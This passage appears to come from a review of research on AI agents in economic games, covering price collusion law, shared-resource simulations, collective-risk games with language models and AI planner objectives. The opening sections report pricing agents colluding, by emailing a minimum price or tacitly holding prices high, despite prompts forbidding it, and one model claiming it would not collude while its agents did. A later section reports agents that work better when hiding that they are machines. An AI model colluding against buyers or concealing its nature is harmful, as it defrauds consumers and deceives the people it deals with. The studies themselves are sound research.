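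Agents that email each other about a minimum price, as in the Vending-Bench Arena, closely resemble an ordinary cartel. Laws against collusion are much harder to apply to two agents that separately learn not to undercut each other. Lee notes that legal scholars disagree about whether existing law covers such cases, and about who should be liable when no human intended to collude.

US cases have so far mostly involved firms that share software. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas hotels restrained trade by each licensing the same pricing program. The Justice Department sued the software company RealPage in 2024 for using landlords' private data to recommend rents, and in November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would limit RealPage's use of such data.

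In 2025, California prohibited businesses from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from pressuring another business to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. It also made it easier for plaintiffs to bring a case without first ruling out that the firms acted independently. The same year, New York prohibited landlords from using software to coordinate rents. Both laws target tools that several firms share, so they may not cover rivals whose separate agents only observe public prices.

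Firms can't count on avoiding responsibility by blaming their pricing software. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines hold a firm responsible for a pricing algorithm it controls. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His remark was about whether a company takes the law seriously and does not settle whether high prices without an agreement are illegal.

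A merchant who wants to obey the law may also find it hard to predict what an agent will do. In an experiment by Fish and colleagues, agents built on GPT-4 charged prices above the competitive level. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not.

### Changing the objective or the market

One way to lower prices would be to include buyers in the sellers' objective. Suppose each agent in the opening example maximises

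own profit + v × buyers' gains

where v is the weight on buyers. The price both agents settle on is then

(1 − v) / (1 + 0.5 × (1 − v))

Raising v from 0 to 0.5 lowers the price from the competitive level of 0.67 to 0.40, and each firm's profit from 0.444 to 0.32. Owners would therefore have little reason to choose an objective with the higher v unless a regulator or a platform required it, and an inspector would have to verify what the agent was maximising.

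Telling agents not to collude is easier, but it may not work. Lee summarises an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and others in which pairs of language models chose how much of two products to sell. In earlier work with this kind of market, each firm had stopped selling the product that its rival could make more cheaply, so both faced less competition. In their experiment, forbidding collusion in the prompt did not reduce it, but enforcement from outside the agents did. Opus 5.5's refusals suggest that training can also work where an instruction fails, but they came in games where collusion meant an open agreement, and a model that refuses to join a cartel might still keep its prices high without one.

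Online marketplaces could make price cuts more profitable, for example by showing the cheapest seller first. In Lee's market, a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while its three rivals stay at the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. If the rivals then charged the competitive price forever, the seller would earn 0.08 per period, so the cut would pay only if the seller's discount factor were below about 0.54. If greater visibility raised the immediate profit to 0.50, the cut would pay at any discount factor below about 0.71.

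Regulators could also look at what agents see and how they learn. Bichler and colleagues argue that an audit has to cover both the prompt and how the firm deploys the model, since summarised histories and infrequent updates led to lower prices in their experiments. But high prices returned in some markets where sellers used different set-ups. One agent repeatedly raised its price to the maximum, and the other learned to stay just below it.

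In Lee's markets, punishing whichever firm raised prices first would usually mean punishing Gemini, which earned less than the models that followed it. A regulator that looked for the firm with the highest profit would find DeepSeek, which had mostly undercut its partners slightly.

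## AI agents in public goods and shared resources

More cooperation is usually welcome between agents that act for households on the same power grid or boats on the same lake, because most of the people who would benefit are also the ones who would have to cooperate. In a market, by contrast, sellers who cooperate do so at their buyers' expense.

### Household agents that schedule electricity use

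Where the price of power varies during the day, a household could let an agent decide when to run the dishwasher or charge the car. A selfish agent picks the cheapest hours that suit its owner. If many agents choose the same hours, grid operators have to switch on more expensive generators, and everyone's price rises.

*Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) illustrates this with two households that each want to run a 5 kW appliance for ten hours, starting at the same time. Power costs $5 per kilowatt-hour when total demand is 5 kW or less. When demand is higher, every kilowatt-hour costs $10. Each hour of delay costs a household $30 in inconvenience.

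| Schedule | Cost to the household that keeps its time | Cost to the other household | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start at the preferred time | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| The other household starts one hour later | $475 | $505 | $980 |
| The other household starts ten hours later | $250 | $550 | $800 |

For each hour a household delays, it saves $25 on its bill but loses $30 to inconvenience, so a selfish agent doesn't delay. The delay also saves the other household $25, so an agent with a prosocial weight above 0.2 would delay. In larger simulations with six households, selfish learning agents sometimes ran up more than twice the highest cost under a centrally planned schedule.

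The two households could take turns, which would cost each of them $400 a day on average. Perera and colleagues analyse this in a simpler game. A clash costs each household 1, having the preferred time alone costs nothing, and letting the other household have it costs 1 + p, where p is between 0 and 1. Taking turns is stable if the discount factor is above p. With p = 0.5, it lowers the average cost by 25%, from 1 to 0.75. But agents did not reliably learn to take turns. At a discount factor of 0.51, simulated populations mostly settled on clashing every day.

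The researchers therefore added a bonus to the agents' objective. An agent receives it only if its schedule cost more than its most profitable choice would have, and both its own costs and everyone else's are below their earlier averages. The bonus grows with the amount the agent gave up, which is $50 for the household that moves by ten hours. The agent can calculate the bonus from total demand and prices alone, so households don't have to reveal their habits. With the bonus, populations learned to take turns even at a discount factor of 0.51.

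The bonus changes the agent's objective but not its owner's costs, and households may save unequal amounts. At a discount factor of 0.51, the household that moves on the first day has a discounted average cost of 0.99 per day, hardly better than clashing, while the one that moves on the second day pays 0.51. When only one side used the bonus, its agents were more likely to move first, so the households without it gained more. Both sides still paid less than if neither had used it.

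An owner therefore has a reason to adopt the bonus if the neighbours never will, but may prefer to wait if they might adopt it first. This problem shrinks as agents become more patient. At a discount factor of 0.95, the two costs are 0.77 and 0.73. All these results come from models and small simulations, and none involved real households.

### Language models that share a fishery

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and others introduced in 2024, tests whether language models can manage a shared resource. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its rules. A lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and each month for 12 months, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. Each agent is told to maximise its own long-run catch. Other versions replace the lake with a pasture, or with a river that factories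 pollute.

With five agents, each can catch 10 tons a month forever, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10 each. The remaining 40 tons grow to 80, and if everyone then catches only what the lake can replace, each gets 8 tons a month. The greedy agent ends the year with 20 + 11 × 8 = 108 tons instead of 120. Overfishing early therefore reduces the agent's own yearly catch, provided the others fish sustainably afterwards.

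According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of models in the original experiments sustained the resource, and most failures came from poor reasoning about long-term consequences. Later researchers got more sustainable results by having agents consider those consequences explicitly. GovSim also has an optional hint that describes what would happen to the resource if every agent took the same amount.

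*Kant-Q* (2026) builds a similar idea into a learning rule and tests it on a simplified version of the fishery, without language models. Its agents learned the one action that works best if everybody takes it, and each caught 120 tons over the year. A comparison group of learners also kept the fishery from collapsing and averaged 113 tons, but shared the catch unequally and overfished in 16% of their monthly decisions. A test that measured only whether the fishery collapsed would have missed this difference. The equal catches in *Kant-Q* follow from its design, since all its agents share one action, and do not show how such an agent would cope with a greedy outsider.

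The language models trained with a team reward in *Avalon-M1* never emptied their fishery either, so collapse is not inevitable for newer models.

### Paying for a target whatever the risk

A group may have to reach a target together or risk losing everything, as with climate change. In the collective-risk game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. Everyone keeps what they have left if the total reaches 120, and otherwise loses it with probability p.

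A player who contributes an equal share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40 × (1 − p), where p is the risk. That is 36 at a risk of 10% and 4 at a risk of 90%. The target is therefore worth reaching only when the risk is above 50%. In the original experiment with people, half of the groups reached the target at a risk of 90% and none did at 10%.

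In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five language models play this game. Six copies of the same model played together at 11 risk levels from 0 to 100%. The basic prompt stated that the group "must" reach the target but gave no goal for the individual player. Another prompt used neutral wording and added that only the player's final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per player. Its last column shows the average payoff across all risk levels with the basic prompt, and the best possible average is 25.5.

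| Model | Basic prompt, no risk | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk | Average payoff, basic prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 5.0 |

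With the basic prompt, every model except Grok contributed about 20 at any risk above zero. A very cautious player might do this even at a risk of 10%, to avoid any chance of losing everything. But four models also contributed when there was no risk. Caution can't explain this, and neither can concern for the group, because these contributions helped nobody. Neutral wording alone did not stop them, but stating the goal almost eliminated them for Claude and Gemini. When the goal was stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted its contribution to the size of the risk.

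When Huynh and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and GPT in separate calls which strategy would earn more, the models mostly answered correctly at low and high risk, but they contributed the same amount in both cases. Misunderstanding the payoffs therefore doesn't seem to fully explain their behavior. They may treat an equal share of the target as the obvious amount to contribute.

Contributing 20 each works well among copies of the same model but can fail with other partners. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, while groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen typically contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. If the five Gemini agents contribute 20 each, the group then reaches only 118, just short of the target. Grok agents kept contributing after their group had reached the target.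 They may have lost track of the total, because the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up.

These mistakes also complicate an owner's choice of agent. Within any one group, whoever contributes least earns most, so an owner who compares only the six members would copy Qwen. When Huynh and colleagues simulated this kind of copying at a risk of 90%, groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly picked models. Copying instead favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk in a population of 30 agents that kept meeting different partners. In that setting, an agent that lowers its own group's success does worse than agents in groups that succeed.

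### People who delegate to agents

People can also choose agents to play this game for them. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) used the same game rules with a risk of 90%. Some participants picked one of five ready-made agents, and others set the rules for their own. In another version, people played alongside agents that earlier participants had programmed, without knowing which players were human.

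| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Ready-made agents chosen by people | 13 of 15 |
| Agents programmed by people | 7 of 8 |
| People and agents together | 11 of 16 |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent works as a commitment. Its owner decides how it will act before anyone free-rides, and cannot later give up in anger or be tempted to change course. Of the people who programmed an agent, 41% made it contribute more when others gave too little, and only 8% made it contribute nothing. However, with so few groups, differences this large could easily arise by chance. Payoffs also varied more between players when agents took part, so greater success may have come with greater inequality.

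A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos et al., 2025), found a drawback. In it, 460 people played in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a risk of 50%. At that risk, reaching the target exactly and contributing nothing have the same expected payoff. Each group played twice, and owners could reprogram their agents only between games.

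When players could contribute only 0, 2 or 4, groups of agents contributed more than groups of people but did not reach the target more often. When players could also contribute 1 or 3, about half of the agent groups succeeded, compared with 91% of the human groups. A person who sees that the group is 3 units short can add them in the last round, but an agent with fixed instructions may leave the group slightly short even if its owner wanted to reach the target. Owners whose group had failed raised their contributions in the second game, so they had not lost interest in cooperating.

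An objective such as "reach the target at the lowest cost" might avoid this problem, because the agent could work out the missing amount itself. The participants could not give such an instruction, because they could only specify how the agent should respond to other players' average contribution and one point at which it should switch to a second set of responses.

### When other people may be using AI

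AI can affect cooperation even if no AI agent plays. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports a one-shot public goods game played in groups of four. Each player had 20 tokens, and every token contributed returned 0.4 to each player in the group. The study compared two sets of about 80 people who were not allowed to use AI. One set knew that nobody in their group could use it, and the other knew that some members might.

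People contributed 9.53 tokens on average in the first case and 7.39 in the second, or 22% less. Each token contributed raises the group's total by 0.6, so if everyone in a group contributed that much less, each member would lose about 1.3 tokens. The difference was only just statistically significant, but people also put in less effort in a second game, where the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's benefit. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected more effort there because they assumed AI would help others see the advantage of coordinating.

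Participants felt less close to group members who might use AI. The share of outright free-riders stayed at 12–13%, but people who matched others' contributions did so less strongly. Whether their caution was justified depends on which AI the others used. When the researchers asked two models for advice on the public goods game 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing 95 times. Gemini 3 Fast recommended contributing nothing 43 times and the full 20 tokens 54 times.

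People playing a single game can rely only on their expectations of others, but in repeated games they can see what others do. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that behaviour, rather than identity, drives cooperation in mixed groups. If so, the loss of trust that Atella-Suri and Kube measured might fade once people see their partners contribute.

### Agents that set an example

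If people and agents respond to what others do, a few reliable contributors might raise everyone's contributions. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in groups of ten computer agents, with no human players. Most were language models, and up to two were simple programs that always contributed everything they had. Each contributed token returned 0.3 to every player.

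Without the programs, the share of wealth that models contributed typically started at about 55% and fell by around 3 percentage points per round. Adding one program stopped the decline, and adding two produced a slow rise. Showing every player's contribution worked about as well as adding one program.

The models then played a single round with nine strangers, keeping only a summary of their beliefs from the first game. Those that had played with generous programs contributed no more than the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash still contributed a lot and GPT-4.1 very little. GPT-4.1 gave more only if it had played with two programs in a game where contributions were visible.

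Hu and colleagues interpret this as compliance without any lasting change in values. Their test was unlikely to detect such a change, because playing a game does not alter a model's weights and only the summary could carry anything over from the first game to the second. The second game was also a single round with strangers, where contributing nothing is the selfish choice, so a model that had learned to cooperate conditionally in the first game might stop in the second without having changed its objective.

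### Agents that nudge people towards fair splits

An agent can also try to make fairness profitable for others. *Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) models a population of simulated people who play the ultimatum game and copy whoever earns most. About one game in ten is with an artificial agent. The agents are more likely to accept higher offers, and they try to offer each person the minimum that person will accept. This gives people a reason to offer more and to demand more.

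Runs ended in one of three ways. In some, everyone became fair, and in others, everyone stayed selfish. In the rest, people made fair offers to the agents but refused offers from each other. People kept making high demands that no human proposer met, because those demands succeeded with the agents, which always tried to meet them. This third outcome disappeared when the agents were stricter, accepting an even split only half the time and lower offers less often.

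In this model, agents could often promote fairness while identifying themselves as machines. But when Cimpeanu and Stewart repeated the analysis with a donation game, the agents tended to be more effective when they hid that they were machines.

An agent that refuses low offers may do more good than one that makes generous offers. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 human proposers and 100 human responders who never swap roles. Proposers offer either 50% or 10% of a sum, and responders accept either both offers or only the 50% offer. When people almost always copied the higher earner, adding about 58 AI responders that rejected the 10% offer was enough to make both groups fair. Adding generous AI proposers did not make both groups fair, however many there were.

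Generous proposers give responders no reason to demand more, because a responder who would accept 10% receives the same 50% from them as one who insists on 50%. A proposer who offers 10% to a strict responder earns nothing, and so has a reason to offer more. Refusal works between two Q-learning agents for the same reason.

Song and colleagues also tried AI proposers that offered 50% only to responders who insisted on it, and 10% to everyone else. This rewarded people for holding out, and it took fewer agents to make the population fair. But these agents deliberately treat undemanding people badly, and the model assumes that each person's minimum acceptable offer is known in advance. An owner who wanted to maximise profit could use the same information to pay everyone as little as possible.

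### What a planner should maximise

A government, utility or online platform could use an AI planner to set taxes, pay subsidies or divide a shared pool. The planner also needs an objective, and maximising cooperation can be the wrong one. In the collective-risk game at a risk of 10%, a planner that got everyone to contribute their share would leave each player with 20 units. If nobody contributed, each would keep 36 on average.

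Cooperation can also cost more to bring about than it is worth. In the public goods game with four players, 10 tokens each and a return to each player of 0.4 per token contributed, a player loses 0.6 tokens by contributing one. A subsidy of just over 0.6 per token would therefore persuade even selfish players to contribute everything. The planner would pay out just over 24 tokens to raise the players' earnings from the game by 24, from 40 to 64.

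If the subsidy reaches the players without loss, it only moves tokens around, and society gains 24. If delivering 1 token costs the planner 2 tokens, for example because of administration, the loss cancels the gain. At a cost of 3, society ends up with 16 tokens, compared with 40 if the planner had done nothing. A planner that maximised cooperation would pay the subsidy in every case.

*Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to compare two objectives for a planner that rewards cooperation. One is to reach a cooperation target with the least spending, and the other is to maximise social welfare, which is the population's total payoff minus what the planner spends. In one experiment, 10,000 agents on a grid played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and copied the most successful one. The planner rewarded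 cooperators who had few cooperating neighbours. The cheapest policy that kept more than 90% of agents cooperating paid about 2.6 per cooperator, but welfare was highest at 3.0, so minimising spending would not have maximised welfare.

The same reward can serve both objectives, as Nguyen and colleagues found in a model where anyone could meet anyone and rewards arrived without loss. When each unit spent was worth more than one unit to the recipient, welfare kept rising with the reward, without limit. A planner maximizing welfare would never stop spending, because the model did not cap its budget.

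Maximising total welfare does not determine who should bear the cost. In the electricity example, the cheapest schedule costs $800 in total whichever household moves. A planner that only minimised the total could move the same household every day. That household would pay $550, compared with $500 without planning. A planner whose objective also included equality would make the two households take turns, and the total cost would stay the same.

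The rule for dividing a pool affects both cooperation and equality. Suppose one player has 10 tokens and three others have 2 each, and the pool still multiplies contributions by 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, dividing the pool equally gives each player 6.4, but selfish players would contribute nothing under this rule. Dividing it in proportion to contributions returns 1.6 to a player for each token contributed, so even selfish players would contribute everything. The richer player then gets 16 and the others get 3.2 each.

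A mixed rule can keep people contributing and reduce the gap. If the planner divides half of the pool in proportion to contributions and half equally, each contributed token returns exactly 1 to its owner, so a proportional share slightly above half makes contributing worthwhile. The richer player then gets about 11.2 and the others about 4.8 each. The group's total is the same under both rules, so a planner that maximised total welfare would not prefer either. One that maximised votes would choose the mixed rule, because three of the four players do better under it.
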